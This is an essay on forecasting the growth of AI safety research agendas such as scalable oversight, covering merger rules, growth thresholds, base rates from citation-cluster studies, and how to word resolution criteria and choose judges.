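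The problem a paper addresses is a better guide to its agenda than the methods it uses. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) applies techniques for making agents act cautiously, first developed in small simulated worlds, to language-model agents. These techniques come from outside the debate and amplification literature, but the paper addresses the supervision of systems that may be more capable than their evaluator, so it is a reasonable candidate for the scalable oversight agenda.

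The best test is to reclassify old and new papers together. The judge collects candidate papers from both years under every name in use, replaces the agenda names with a neutral placeholder, hides the dates and shuffles the papers. Two coders then apply the frozen definition to all of them, without the names, so they can't accept a paper because of its label. Coding both years at once also means a coder who has become stricter or more lenient since 2026 applies the same standard to both years.

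In the first section's invented example, 120 papers met the definition in 2026 and 210 did in 2028. Suppose 110 of the 2026 papers used the words "scalable oversight", but only 90 of the 2028 papers did because the rest had switched to "amplified oversight". A search for the old name would show a fall of 18%, although the agenda had grown by 75%.

### What clustering can detect

Dynamic clustering is a way to look for mergers and splits without using agendas' names. It groups papers by their citations in successive, overlapping periods, then matches the groups across periods. For example, it might cluster papers from 2024 to 2026, separately cluster those from 2025 to 2027, and compare how the papers from 2025 and 2026 are grouped each time. It counts a merger if most of the shared papers from two old clusters fall in the same new one, and a split if one old cluster's shared papers divide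 between two new ones.

Whether a merged agenda counts as continuing or ended depends on how the algorithm measures a match between clusters. Suppose all 40 papers of a small agenda end up in a later cluster of 200. Measured by the share of the old cluster's papers that moved there, the match is 100%. But a common measure of overlap divides the number of shared papers by the number of distinct papers across both clusters, which gives 40/200, or 20%. An algorithm that required 50% on that measure would classify the small agenda as ended.

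Finer clustering settings produce more splits, and a widely cited survey can pull separate agendas into one cluster. Two communities that work on the same problem but don't cite each other's papers stay in separate clusters, as may have happened with interpretability researchers. The newest papers have few citations, so a merger may become visible only after the forecast has resolved.

ETO warns that the clusters in its *Map of Science*, the largest public map, do not capture "branching, budding, merging". New articles join existing clusters until the next full rebuild, so if two agendas merged in 2027, the map would divide the joint papers between the two old clusters, and both agendas would appear to be growing separately. A rebuild might put those papers in one cluster, but ETO sometimes changes its method too, and that alone can move papers between clusters. According to the documentation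 for its *Research Cluster Dataset*, ETO began using text similarity as well as citations in late 2025. Clustering is best used to flag papers for the judge to read.

### One merger under five rules

A judge who knows that two agendas have merged still has to decide how many of the joint papers belong to each. In an invented example, agenda A has 40 papers a year and agenda B has 60 when someone forecasts that A will at least double. They merge into C, which has 180 papers in the year of resolution.

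| Rule | Papers credited to A | Growth factor | Did A double? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the name | 0 | 0 | No |
| Let A inherit everything | 180 | 4.5 | Yes |
| Divide by starting size | 72 | 1.8 | No |
| Recount under A's frozen definition | 90 | 2.25 | Yes |
| Annul the forecast | None | None | No outcome |

Following the name takes little effort, and two judges will nearly always agree on the result. The rule is sensible for someone who wants to know whether a term will catch on, but for anyone else it treats a change of vocabulary as the end of a line of research. The result also depends on which name the merged agenda happens to keep. If it had kept A's name, all 180 papers would have counted toward A.

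Inheritance suits a doctoral student who trains in A and could later take a job anywhere in C. It also suits a pure relabeling, where A has no partner whose papers it could acquire. In a merger, however, it counts the partner's existing papers as growth. B would get credit for tripling and A for more than quadrupling, although the two together grew by only 80%. Even if C had published 100 papers, the same as A and B combined before the merger, A would still have passed the threshold at 2.5 times its starting size. The smaller agenda gains most from this rule. The 2023 list gives rough guesses of about five people working on Open Agency Architecture and one on provably safe systems. Under inheritance, the merger alone would have given provably safe systems sixfold growth without anyone new joining.

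Dividing C's papers between A and B in proportion to their starting sizes avoids this double counting, and nobody has to read the papers. A had 40% of the original papers, so it receives 40% of C's, which is 72. But the rule always gives A and B the same growth factor, 1.8 here, so it can't help a funder who wanted to know which of them would grow faster. It would give A 72 papers even if everyone in C had stopped working on A's problem.

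A recount under A's frozen definition measures the work that the forecast was about, but someone has to read 180 abstracts. Some papers will also meet both A's and B's definitions. If B's recount gives 120, then 30 papers count for both agendas, and the two results add up to 210. This double counting is acceptable when each agenda has its own forecast, but not when the forecast is about shares of a fixed total. The outcome can also depend on a few borderline cases, since A would miss the threshold if a stricter coder removed 11 of its 90 papers. Finally, a definition can go out of date. If C's researchers discover a better version of A's problem, A's old definition may exclude the work that its supporters now care about most.

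Annulling a forecast spares the judge an arbitrary decision, which is useful when the original forecast had no definition to apply. But it also discards the work that went into the forecast and distorts the record in ways that are hard to see afterward.

For most forecasts of an agenda's growth, the recount is the best of the five rules, because it is the only one whose result depends on how much work people do on A's problem after the merger. The other four are better kept for forecasts explicitly about a name or about the merged agenda as a whole.

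### Scoring a forecast that had no rule

Many existing forecasts have no rule for mergers. Suppose a forecaster gave a 70% chance that agenda A would double. The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, so lower is better. The score is (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if A doubled and (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49 if it didn't.

The judge should report the score under every rule consistent with what the forecaster wrote: 0.09 under inheritance or a recount, 0.49 under the name or a division by size, and no score under annulment. Averaging 0.09 and 0.49 would give 0.29, a score the forecaster could not have received whatever happened. A forecast about "papers that call themselves A" is consistent only with the name rule, while one that describes A's research problem rules it out. "A will double" is consistent with all the rules.

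The gap between the two scores is |1 − 2p|, where p is the forecast probability. It is 0 for a forecast of 50%, 0.4 for 70% and 0.9 for 95%, so missing rules affect the scores of confident forecasts most.

The choice of resolution rule affects a forecaster's average score less over a longer record, but it can still matter. Suppose 17 of 20 forecasts resolved cleanly, with an average Brier score of 0.20, and the other three gave a 70% chance of doubling to agendas that later merged. The average for all 20 is 0.18 if the merged agendas count as having doubled and 0.24 if they don't. A ranking of two forecasters is reliable only if it holds under every defensible rule.

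### Why annulling every merger biases the record

Annulling forecasts about merged agendas would skew the results, because mergers don't happen at random. Successful agendas attract partners, and companies absorb methods that work. RLHF became so useful that it left the list of safety topics, so a rule that annulled forecasts about absorbed agendas would exclude one of the field's largest cases of growth. A small agenda may also join a larger one because its researchers can't find the people or money to continue alone.

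Suppose that 30 of 100 agendas double their output, as measured by a recount, and that 20 of the 100 merge, including 12 of the 30 that doubled. If the judge annuls the forecasts for all merged agendas, 18 of the remaining 80 doubled, so the apparent base rate falls from 30% to 22.5%. A forecaster who gave every agenda a well-judged 30% now looks too optimistic. If only 2 of the 20 merged agendas had doubled, the remaining base rate would be 28 out of 80, or 35%, and the same forecaster would look too pessimistic. The judge can't correct for this bias without recounting the merged agendas, which annulment was meant to avoid.

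Annulment also lets people escape a bad forecast. Small agendas are easy to rename. Alex Altair commented on the 2024 list that the entry "Altair agent foundations", which Altair put at two full-time people, was now called Dovetail research. Nothing suggests that this was related to a forecast, but if renaming an agenda annulled forecasts about it, two people could cancel any forecast about their own work by announcing a new name in a comment.

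### Clauses for mergers, splits and new names

The following clauses apply the recount rule to the scalable oversight forecast. They use the frozen definition and the paper measure already chosen, which is the agenda's share of safety papers at three conferences.

1. The frozen definition alone decides whether a paper belongs to scalable oversight. A paper that meets it counts under any name, and a paper that fails it does not count even if its title contains the words "scalable oversight".
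2. The judge searches the starting year and the final year with the same list of names. The list includes names that came into use after the forecast date.
3. If scalable oversight merges with another agenda, the judge reads the merged agenda's papers and counts those that meet the frozen definition. A paper that also belongs to the other agenda counts in full.
4. If scalable oversight splits, the judge counts the papers that meet the definition in all the resulting agendas, and counts each paper once.
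5. A paper that meets the definition counts even if its authors or the conference tracker no longer treat it as safety research. The judge adds such papers to both the agenda's count and the total of safety papers, in both years.
6. A merger, a split, absorption or a change of name is never a reason to annul the forecast.

The definition's exclusion of grading that only saves money keeps the fifth clause from letting in a flood of ordinary product research.

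A forecaster who cares about the merged agenda as a whole can replace the third clause with this one: "If scalable oversight merges with other agendas, the judge counts all papers of the merged agenda, and the starting value becomes the combined starting value of every agenda that joined." In the example of A and B, the judge then compares 180 papers with 100, so the merger itself adds no growth.

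## Choosing the horizon, the growth threshold and the base rate

The judge recounts papers under the frozen definition and compares scalable oversight's share of safety papers in the starting year with its share in the final year. Beforehand, the forecaster has to choose how many years lie between the two and how large a rise counts as growth, and estimate how often comparable agendas rise that much. A 25% rise is large for one year and modest for five, so the threshold should depend on the horizon. The base rate depends on both, so a forecaster who shortens the horizon from three years to two has to estimate it again.

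### Yearly rates and total growth

A growth rate of g a year, sustained for h years, multiplies the starting value by (1 + g)^h. Growth of 8% a year for three years gives a total rise of 26% (1.08³ = 1.26), and an agenda that triples in three years grows by 44% a year (3^(1/3) − 1 = 0.44).

| Total growth | Yearly rate over one year | Over three years | Over five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26% | 26% | 8% | 5% |
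| 50% | 50% | 14% | 8% |
| 100% (doubling) | 100% | 26% | 15% |
| 200% (tripling) | 200% | 44% | 25% |

The figure 26% appears twice under three years, once as a total and once as a yearly rate. Unless the forecaster specifies which is meant, a forecast of "26% growth over three years" could mean either a rise of about a quarter or a doubling.

Growth in an agenda's papers also has to be converted into growth in its share. The number of papers accepted at the three machine-learning conferences rose 2.45-fold from 2022 to 2025, or 35% a year. An agenda whose share of those papers grew by 8% a year therefore had to publish 2.45 × 1.26 = 3.1 times as many papers in 2025 as in 2022. The number of safety papers rose 15.5-fold, so an agenda that tripled its output lost four-fifths of its share of safety papers. To triple that share, an agenda had to publish more than 46 times as many papers.

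*Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research* counts 100 papers on mechanistic interpretability in 2025 and projects perhaps 300 to 500 a year by 2027, which is growth of 73% to 124% a year. In the arXiv keyword counts in *A genealogy of AI safety*, all safety papers rose from 890 in 2023 to 3,813 in 2025, or 107% a year. If that rate continued, mechanistic interpretability would reach about 430 papers in 2027 just by keeping up with the field, which is within the projected range.

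### The 8% rule and the past peak

The largest test of growth forecasts for research topics covers all of science. In *A novel approach to predicting exceptional growth in research*, Klavans, Boyack and Murdick (2020) sorted tens of millions of papers from the citation database Scopus into about 100,000 citation clusters, once with data up to 2012 and again with data up to 2018. For each year, they predicted whether each cluster would show "exceptional growth" over the next three years, then checked the predictions.

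They define growth as

G = (S_target / S_peak)^(1 / (target year − peak year))

where S is the cluster's share of all publications, the target year is three years after the forecast, and the peak year is the one with the highest share up to the forecast date. A cluster grows exceptionally if G exceeds 1.08, which is 8% a year. The threshold comes from business analysts, who have long used revenue growth of 10% to pick out promising markets. Since the number of publications grew by about 2% a year, 8% growth in share corresponds to about 10% growth in papers.

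Measuring from the peak avoids counting a recovery as growth. In one of their examples, a cluster's share peaked in 2012, dipped by 2014 and then rose until 2017. The share grew by 14.8% a year from 2014, the forecast year, which would easily meet the growth threshold, but by only 6.3% a year from the peak, which does not.

Other studies measure growth from a different starting point. *Multi-Dimensional Knowledge Profiling with Large-Scale Literature Database and Hierarchical Retrieval* (2026), which maps topics in AI research, uses the compound growth rate over the past two years. A forecaster could also use an average of several years as the starting point. Suppose, with invented figures, that scalable oversight accounts for 9% of safety papers in 2024, 6% in 2025, 7% in 2026 and 9% in 2028.

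| Starting value (invented figures) | Share at the start | Share in 2028 | Growth | Did it grow by a quarter? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last year, 2026 | 7.0% | 9.0% | 29% | Yes |
| Average of 2024 to 2026 | 7.3% | 9.0% | 23% | No |
| Past peak, 2024 | 9.0% | 9.0% | None | No |

Measuring growth from a single year is risky if something unusual happened that year. *Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields* (2026) shows a fall in AI papers in 2012 only because some conferences did not take place. *Whose Safety?* includes no papers from the language-processing conference NAACL for 2020 or 2023, but 561 for 2024. NAACL's return accounts for 15% of the apparent rise in all papers between 2023 and 2024.

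The peak rule also has a weakness in a field this young. There were only 48 safety papers in 2022, so a single extra paper could create a peak that an agenda would take years to beat. The rule works better for clusters with dozens of papers a year.

### Why size matters

Small topics are more likely to pass percentage thresholds by chance. Klavans and colleagues point out that a cluster with five papers needs only seven papers three years later to pass the 8% rule. If papers appear at random, with a constant average of five a year, the chance of seven or more in a given year is about 24%. A cluster that averages 20 papers a year needs 26, and the chance of that is about 11%. For an agenda with 117 papers, the estimate for scalable oversight in 2026, the chance of passing is below 1%.

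They therefore report results both for all clusters and for those with at least 20 papers in the forecast year. They chose 20 because it was roughly the smallest size that any user of such forecasts had cared about. They also noticed that many very small clusters survive only a few years.

### Base rates by stage

How often a sizeable cluster grew exceptionally depended mostly on whether its share was then at its highest.

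| Years since the peak | Clusters in 2013 | Grew exceptionally by 2016 | Clusters in 2015 | Grew exceptionally by 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5,397 | 17.9% | 4,585 | 22.9% |
| 1 | 2,379 | 6.7% | 2,155 | 7.9% |
| 2 | 1,814 | 1.6% | 1,558 | 3.1% |
| 3 or more | 17,712 | 0.1% | 14,602 | 0.1% |

Part of this pattern follows from the definition. A cluster that peaked three years before the forecast must average 8% growth a year for six years, which puts it 59% above its old peak. A cluster at its peak when the forecast is made needs to grow only 26%. The low figures in the last row show that old topics rarely exceed their old peaks by a wide margin, but they don't show how often old topics recover.

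The base rate also depends on the candidate population. In the 2013 data, 1,177 sizeable clusters grew exceptionally, which is 1.3% of all 91,726 clusters on the map and 4.3% of the 27,302 with at least 20 papers. Among sizeable clusters at their peak, the rate is 17.9%. A forecaster who compares scalable oversight with all clusters will start from a probability about 14 times lower than one who compares it with sizeable clusters at their peak. The rate also varies by field. In 2014, 5.3% of sizeable computing clusters grew exceptionally, compared with 2.1% of those in medicine.

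*AI Research Funding Portfolios and Extreme Growth* (Rahkovsky, Toney and colleagues, 2021) applied the same method to a larger collection of papers. It forecast that 161 of 600 AI clusters, or 27%, would grow exceptionally between May 2020 and May 2023, compared with 3% to 4% of clusters in general. This suggests that a base rate from all of science is too low for AI, but 27% isn't itself a base rate because it counts forecasts rather than outcomes.

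### The Critical Success Index

To test their forecasts, Klavans and colleagues used the Critical Success Index (CSI), a score from weather forecasting:

CSI = TP / (TP + FP + FN)

TP (true positives) is the number of topics that the forecaster correctly said would grow. FP (false positives) is the number that the forecaster wrongly said would grow, and FN (false negatives) is the number that grew but weren't on the forecaster's list. The score ignores topics that the forecaster correctly left out. If 95% of topics don't grow, someone who predicts no growth anywhere is right 95% of the time but has a CSI of zero.

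Klavans and colleagues use a CSI of 25% as their benchmark. It comes from FUSE, a program that the US intelligence research agency IARPA ran from 2011 to 2017 to detect emerging technologies. According to their preprint, FUSE's staff consulted potential users and chose the lowest accuracy an analyst would find useful: a third of the listed topics should grow, and the list should include half of all the topics that grow. If 100 topics grow, such a list has 150 topics, of which 50 grow and 100 don't, and it misses the other 50. The CSI is 50 / (50 + 100 + 50) = 25%, which is about as good as forecasts of major storms three days ahead.

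The forecasts themselves rank clusters by a weighted sum of four indicators:

score = 0.292 × stage + 0.473 × youth of papers + 0.100 × change in youth of references + 0.113 × papers in top journals

Stage is 1 / (years since the peak + 1). The youth of papers is high if most of a cluster's papers from the past decade are recent. The third indicator rises when a cluster starts citing newer work than it used to, and the fourth is the number of papers in 250 leading journals. All four are standardized, and the last three are also transformed to limit the effect of extreme values.

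With small clusters included, the method missed the 25% benchmark in every year on both maps. Without them, it passed in every year on the newer map and in all but the last three years of data on the older one. The dip in those years remains unexplained. In the 2014 test on the older map, 43% of the computing clusters predicted to grow exceptionally did so, and the predictions included 65% of all computing clusters that grew exceptionally, for a CSI of about 35%. Eight of the ten highest-ranked computing clusters grew exceptionally, including the internet of things, which grew 55% a year. The method did worst in a field that includes politics, law and economics, where its CSI was about 13%.

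These results are probably somewhat better than a real forecaster could have achieved. The newer map used citations from after the forecast dates to form its clusters, a kind of leakage. The older map has two forecast years without that problem, 2013 and 2014, but Klavans and colleagues used the same two years to set the weights. They also set each list's length at 1.5 times the number of clusters that later grew, a number nobody could have known at the time.

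A much simpler rule, predicting exceptional growth for every sizeable cluster at its peak, also does fairly well. Its CSI would have been 17% in 2013 and 22% in 2015, calculated from the table above. The full method beats this rule, but by less than it beats guessing.

Rahkovsky and colleagues tested the method on three earlier periods in their own data, and its CSI averaged only 17%. The average for AI clusters was 19%, but individual results ranged from 8% to 43%, mainly because the clustering algorithm is partly random and put different clusters in the AI group each time.

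The 25% benchmark makes sense only when growth is rare, because a forecaster who lists every topic in the population gets a CSI equal to the base rate.

### How often safety agendas triple

The citation map is of little help for safety agendas. CSET's *Exploring Clusters of Research in Three Areas of AI Safety* searched it for work on robustness, interpretability and reward learning. According to a summary by Acharya (2022), one of the paper's two authors, the search found eight clusters with a significant amount of such research. With only eight clusters, one more or one fewer growing would change the base rate by 12.5 percentage points.

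The conference tracker has 12 subdomains with at least ten papers each over eight years. Its published totals allow a rough estimate of the base rate of tripling from 2022 to 2025. Of all the tracker's safety papers, 32% are from 2025, and the table is based on the assumption that this share is the same in each subdomain. The last two columns give the largest number of papers a subdomain could have had in 2022 and still have tripled by 2025.

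| Subdomain | Papers, 2019 to 2026 | Estimated papers in 2025 | Most in 2022 for a tripling in papers | Most in 2022 for a tripling in share of safety papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 657 | 210 | 70 | 4 |
| Alignment training | 457 | 146 | 48 | 3 |
| Adversarial robustness | 298 | 95 | 31 | 2 |
| Red-teaming | 286 | 91 | 30 | 1 |
| Safeguards | 199 | 64 | 21 | 1 |
| Scalable oversight | 164 | 52 | 17 | 1 |
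| Dangerous-capability evaluations | 55 | 18 | 6 | 0 |
| Monitoring | 53 | 17 | 5 | 0 |
| Multi-agent safety | 45 | 14 | 4 | 0 |
| Scheming and deception | 34 | 11 | 3 | 0 |
| Agent foundations | 27 | 9 | 3 | 0 |
| Policy and governance | 26 | 8 | 2 | 0 |

The subdomains had 48 papers in total in 2022, so the six largest almost certainly tripled their output by 2025. The most likely exceptions are small, older agendas such as agent foundations, which would not have tripled if it had four papers in 2022. A fair estimate is that 10 to 12 of the 12 subdomains tripled, a base rate of 83% to 100%. Subdomains with no papers in 2022 have no defined growth factor, so a stricter forecaster would exclude them from the population.

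A tripling in share was much rarer. The last six subdomains are too small to have tripled their share from even one paper. Adversarial robustness could have tripled its share only if it started with at most two papers, but it was the largest subdomain in 2022, so it must have had at least three. The remaining five could have tripled their share only if they started with between one and four papers.

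Interpretability probably didn't triple its share of AI safety papers. In the arXiv counts from *A genealogy of AI safety*, interpretability papers rose from 81 to 657 between 2022 and 2025, but the safety total rose slightly faster, from 427 to 3,813. Alignment training more likely did, since papers on RLHF and related methods rose from 43 to 1,777, though much of that was ordinary engineering. Red-teaming and safeguards may also have tripled their share. *Whose Safety?* reports that work on robustness, defenses, control and threat modeling rose from 18% of safety papers in 2020 to 60% in 2025, but that is a longer period and the 2020 figure represents only about six papers.

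If two of the 12 agendas tripled their share, the base rate is 17%, with the usual 95% interval running from about 5% to 45%. That interval is too narrow because it treats the agendas as independent, when shares add up to 100% and a gain for one agenda has to come from the others. The tracker's data list every paper with its year and subdomain, so a forecaster can replace these estimates with exact counts in an afternoon, but the small number of agendas would still be a problem.

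For an established agenda, the chance of tripling its share is far lower than 17%. On these estimates, no subdomain with five or more papers in 2022 tripled its share. A minimum of 20 papers, as in the study of citation clusters, would have left at most two subdomains in the population.

The near-universal tripling in papers also depends on the definition of safety. *Brainrot* (2026) uses a broader definition and a slightly different set of conferences. It reports a rise from about 600 safety papers in 2022 to over 2,000 in 2025, while safety's share of all papers rose only from 9% to 12%. In that data, an agenda that kept its share of safety papers roughly tripled, and one whose share fell by more than a tenth may not have. Perhaps half the agendas would meet a threshold of tripling. Growth also depends on the period. The *TAI Safety Bibliographic Database*, an earlier collection of work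 on the safety of transformative AI, shows fewer technical papers in 2020 than in 2019, so a forecaster could not have counted on growth every year.

### One, three or five years

Much of the outcome of a one-year forecast is already fixed when the forecast is made. A grant awarded in January 2027 can't affect the papers at ICLR 2027, one of the three conferences in the 2027 count, because they have already been submitted. Databases add further delay. Rahkovsky and colleagues assumed that a paper would take 150 days after publication to appear in theirs. A one-year forecast is still useful as practice, because the forecaster soon finds out whether the definition, the data and the judge work as planned.

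A three-year horizon gives new grants and hires time to produce papers. Klavans and colleagues consider three to four years best for forecasts based on publications. They think publication delays make such models unsuitable for horizons under two years, and they doubt the models work beyond five years because the structure of research changes too fast. They tested only three-year forecasts, so this range reflects their judgment rather than measured accuracy at other horizons.

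There is little direct evidence of how accuracy falls as the horizon lengthens, but some of the decline comes from compounding. If a forecaster expects an agenda to grow by 20% a year and it grows by 30%, the outcome is 8% above the forecast after one year, 27% after three and 49% after five. The 2022 headcount model missed by a similar amount over three years. It forecast 484 FTEs for 2025, and *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* first reported 620, which is 28% higher, though part of the gap comes from the change in method.

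Momentum also fades quickly. A share at its highest level so far is the best single sign of growth in the cluster data, yet only 31% of the clusters at such a peak in 2011 reached a higher share in 2012. The figure was also 31% for clusters at a peak in 2017 that reached a higher share in 2018.

A five-year forecast also gives slow feedback. Someone who makes one every December, starting in 2026, will have made six before the first is scored in early 2032. The horizon still matches some decisions well, such as a doctoral student's choice of topic, and it is worth including as long as the forecaster doesn't expect to learn much from it soon.

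The pace of AI since 2025 is a reason to prefer shorter horizons than the older research suggests. The cluster base rates come from years when the world's publications grew by 2% a year, whereas ICLR's submissions have just tripled within one year. An agenda can probably gain or lose share faster than a citation cluster could in 2013. If so, large gains and losses are both more common, and the old base rates are too low for a given horizon. Nobody can check this properly until there are several years of data from after the change in pace.

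### Values for the scalable oversight forecast

Asking the same question with several resolution dates avoids relying on a single horizon. Each extra date adds a few days of reading for the judge. For all the dates below, the starting value is the agenda's share of safety papers in 2026, and the threshold is a rise of at least a quarter.

| Papers from | Judge reads the data on | Wait from the end of 2026 | Yearly growth in share needed |
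|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | March 31, 2028 | 15 months | 25% |
| 2028 | March 31, 2029 | 27 months | 12% |
| 2029 | March 31, 2030 | 39 months | 8% |
| 2031 | March 31, 2032 | 63 months | 5% |

The main forecast is for 2028, which leaves time for new work to appear but doesn't rely on the research system of 2026 lasting until 2031. If scalable oversight has 7% of safety papers in 2026, it needs 8.75% in 2028 to meet the growth threshold. The starting value uses 2026 alone because earlier shares rest on too few papers and mostly predate the surge in AI-assisted writing. The forecaster should publish the 2025 share next to it, so that readers can tell whether a later rise is new growth or a recovery from a low 2026 share.

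A growth threshold of 25% is high enough to exclude most random variation but low enough to be reached sometimes. With about 117 papers in each year and no real change, random variation would produce a rise of at least 10% roughly one time in four, but a rise of at least 25% only about one time in 25. Tripling would take the agenda from 7% to 21% of all safety papers, and a forecast of tripling would almost always resolve as no.

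A reasonable base rate for the 2028 forecast is 20%, though anything from 10% to 35% would be defensible. The estimate is based on sizeable clusters at their peak, of which 18% to 23% grew by at least 26% in three years. Two years give an agenda less time to grow, but the faster pace of AI research makes large changes more likely, and I can't tell which effect is stronger. The arXiv counts for interpretability provide a small check. Relative to all safety papers, interpretability fell by 29% from 2021 to 2023 and by 38% from 2022 to 2024, then rose by 23% from 2023 to 2025. It came close to the threshold in one of these three overlapping periods but never passed it.

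If the 2026 share is lower than the 2025 share, scalable oversight is no longer at its peak. The cluster data would then suggest 7% to 8%, which is too low here because Klavans and colleagues measure growth from the peak, while this forecast counts a recovery from 2026 as growth. The forecaster should also give each date on the ladder its own probability. The probabilities needn't rise with later dates, since an agenda can pass 8.75% in 2028 and fall back below it in 2029.

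## Writing the resolution text and naming who decides

A forecaster could combine the choices made so far into a single question and publish it in December 2026. Annex A contains the frozen definition and Annex B the clauses for mergers, splits and new names, both copied word for word from earlier sections.

Will scalable oversight's share of the AI safety papers at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS be at least a quarter higher in 2028 than in 2026?

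1. Purpose: to find out whether research on supervising AI systems whose work people can't reliably check is taking up more of the safety research at the main machine-learning conferences.
2. Definition: a paper counts if it meets the definition in Annex A. Position papers and surveys count on the same terms.
3. Measure: a year's share is the number of accepted papers that meet the definition, divided by the number of safety papers. The judges use the final titles and abstracts of papers that the conference tracker classes as safety or truthfulness, and add any match from the truthfulness class to both numbers.
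4. Starting value and threshold: the starting value is the share for 2026. The answer is yes if the share for 2028 is at least 1.25 times as large, calculated from the paper counts without rounding.
5. Source: the tracker's public data files. The organizer saves them in a public archive on March 31, 2027, and again on March 31, 2029.
6. Reading date: the judges use the files saved on March 31, 2029, and publish the answer by May 31. Nobody may settle the question earlier.
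7. Successors: Annex B applies if the agenda merges, splits or changes its name.
8. Fallback: if the files lack a conference for either year, the judges take the papers from the conferences' own lists and sort both years with the tracker's published prompts and a single language model. If a conference has no list for one of the years, they leave it out of both.
9. Revisions: both shares come from the files saved in 2029, even if the tracker has changed its figures for 2026. Later changes have no effect.
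10. Judges: two named people code the papers separately, and a third settles their differences. None of them may forecast on this question or judge their own papers. A language model may screen out papers first if the judges check 200 of its rejections from each year. The organizer names two substitutes in advance.
11. Annulment: the organizer annuls the question only if fewer than two of the three conferences have lists of accepted papers for both years.
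12. Gaps: if something happens that these clauses don't cover, the judges choose the reading that best fits the purpose and publish their reasons.
13. Changes: the wording stays the same after the first forecast. The organizer may answer questions about it in a public, dated log.

### The dispute behind each clause

The definition prevents arguments over a term that everyone thought they understood. People can disagree even about "suit", a much clearer term than "scalable oversight". Polymarket, a site where people trade on the outcomes of events, had a market on whether Volodymyr Zelenskyy would wear a suit before July 2025. *Can LLMs Help Decentralized Dispute Arbitration?* (Wen, Zhou and Huang, 2026) describes how traders disagreed about whether the dark jacket, shirt and trousers he wore to a NATO summit were a suit. The market, with over $200 million in trades, ended in a vote for "No"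 and a backlash.

The ban on rounding can decide the outcome. If 117 of 1,660 safety papers qualify as scalable oversight in 2026, the share is 7.05%. If there are 3,000 safety papers in 2028, 265 of them would have to qualify, but someone who had rounded the starting share to 7% would accept 263.

If the resolution text doesn't name a source, the judge can choose the answer by choosing where to look. *When do prophets profit in prediction markets?* (2026), a test of betting by language models, leaves out a market on AI rankings because plausible rankings can disagree on the same day, so the outcome depended on which one the operator picked.

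A named source can also change before anyone checks it. In *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026) used language models to resolve a question about whether a US government web page would list certain grants between October and December 2025. One model answered from the current page because its "last updated" date fell within that period. Another sometimes found archived snapshots from those months, which is the only rigorous way to resolve the question. With the archive clause, the judge of the scalable oversight question won't have to rely on someone else having saved the page.

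The reading date guards against answers being proposed too early, the most common cause of disputes on Polymarket. A participant there puts up a deposit and proposes an answer, which stands unless someone challenges it. After a challenge, holders of a digital token called UMA can vote on the answer. Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *The Oracle Is Not Enough*, found that more than half of the challenges they studied concerned answers proposed before the specified time. In March 2025, someone proposed "Yes" too early in a market on whether Ukraine would agree to a US mineral deal before April. "Yes" survived the challenge and became final, even though there was no qualifying agreement. Liu and colleagues warn that voters can hold positions in the markets they judge, so the judges of the scalable oversight question may not forecast on it.

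The fallback can prevent annulments. An expert checked 100 of Bosse and colleagues' questions by hand and concluded that three needed annulling, all because data were unavailable. For one question, a government shutdown had stopped the data series. For the other two, the permitted sources had never published the required figures. A substitute source might have allowed some of these questions to be resolved.

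The revision clause prevents a change in the tracker from being counted as growth. Suppose that in 2028 the tracker's compilers adopt a stricter prompt that drops a fifth of safety papers from every year, but none on scalable oversight. Every year's share for that agenda would then be a quarter higher. A judge who compared the 2028 share from the new files with the 2026 share from the old ones would answer yes even if the research hadn't changed. With the clause, forecasters won't know the exact starting value until 2029, although the 2027 copy should give a close estimate.

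A short list of grounds for annulment keeps people from cancelling a question because they dislike the answer. The gaps clause handles surprises that don't justify annulment. For instance, the organizers of the 2024 World Blitz Chess Championship declared two winners, Carlsen and Nepomniachtchi, but according to *Unravelling the Probabilistic Forest* (2025), Polymarket's rules allowed only one outcome to be true.

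The last clause protects people who have already forecast. Nechepurenko (2026), in *Resolution Is Not Settlement, Part I*, counted 1,549 clarifications from Polymarket's question creators. Of the clarifications that Nechepurenko could match to a request for an answer, 83% came after the request but before anyone had proposed an answer. Many clarifications are probably harmless, but anyone who forecast before one appeared was working from a different text.

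### How often questions fail

Mahrous (2026), in *What Prediction-Market Contracts Reveal at Launch*, found disputes in 1,634 of 529,408 Polymarket markets, or 0.31%. Nechepurenko counted proposed answers rather than markets and found 1,604 disputes over 159,447 answers, about 1%. *Unlocking the Forecasting Economy* (2026) also puts disputed markets below 1%. The three figures cover different sets of markets. In Mahrous's full set of 802,863 markets, 0.4% ended in an even split, a void or some other irregular settlement.

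Metaculus, where most questions involve no money, annuls a far larger share. According to FutureSearch's *Evaluating AI Forecasting At Scale*, it annuls roughly 8% of its questions because of ambiguity or other issues. Bosse and colleagues estimate a rate of about 4% for their own machine-written questions, with a 95% interval from 1% to 8%. Questions about research agendas resemble those on Metaculus more than Polymarket's thousands of markets on sports results and 15-minute cryptocurrency prices. Someone who writes 25 of them should therefore expect about two to be annulled, unless the fallbacks are unusually good.

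In Mahrous's data, traders disputed 0.08% of markets that settle from an automatic price feed, compared with 1.01% of those without an identifiable source. Disputes were also more common when the rules were harder to read. The odds of a dispute were 23% higher for each additional school grade of reading difficulty, which is a good reason to put the long definition and the successor clauses in annexes.

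Markets with any clause for special cases had 3.8 times the odds of a dispute as markets without one, but among markets with such clauses, those that covered more cases had lower odds. Mahrous attributes the higher odds to people writing these clauses when they expect trouble. If so, one hurried clause is a warning sign, and the remedy is to cover more cases rather than delete the clause. These are correlations, so they don't show how many disputes better wording would prevent.

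### A rule, a person, a panel or a language model

A short program could resolve the scalable oversight question without human judges by comparing the share of the tracker's own scalable oversight category in the two years. The arithmetic would be indisputable, but the result would depend on the tracker's definition of the agenda instead of the frozen one.

| Who decides | How they would settle this question | Main advantage | Main risk |
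|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanical rule | Count the tracker's own category | Anyone can repeat it in minutes | The category misses papers or changes its meaning |
| Single judge | Read the candidate papers and apply the definition | Cheap and fairly consistent | One person's habits or interests settle every close case |
| Panel | Code separately, then settle differences | Members catch each other's mistakes | Cost, and members who share the same blind spot |
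| Language model | Apply the definition to every abstract | Reads thousands of papers at little cost | Repeats the same mistake across many papers |

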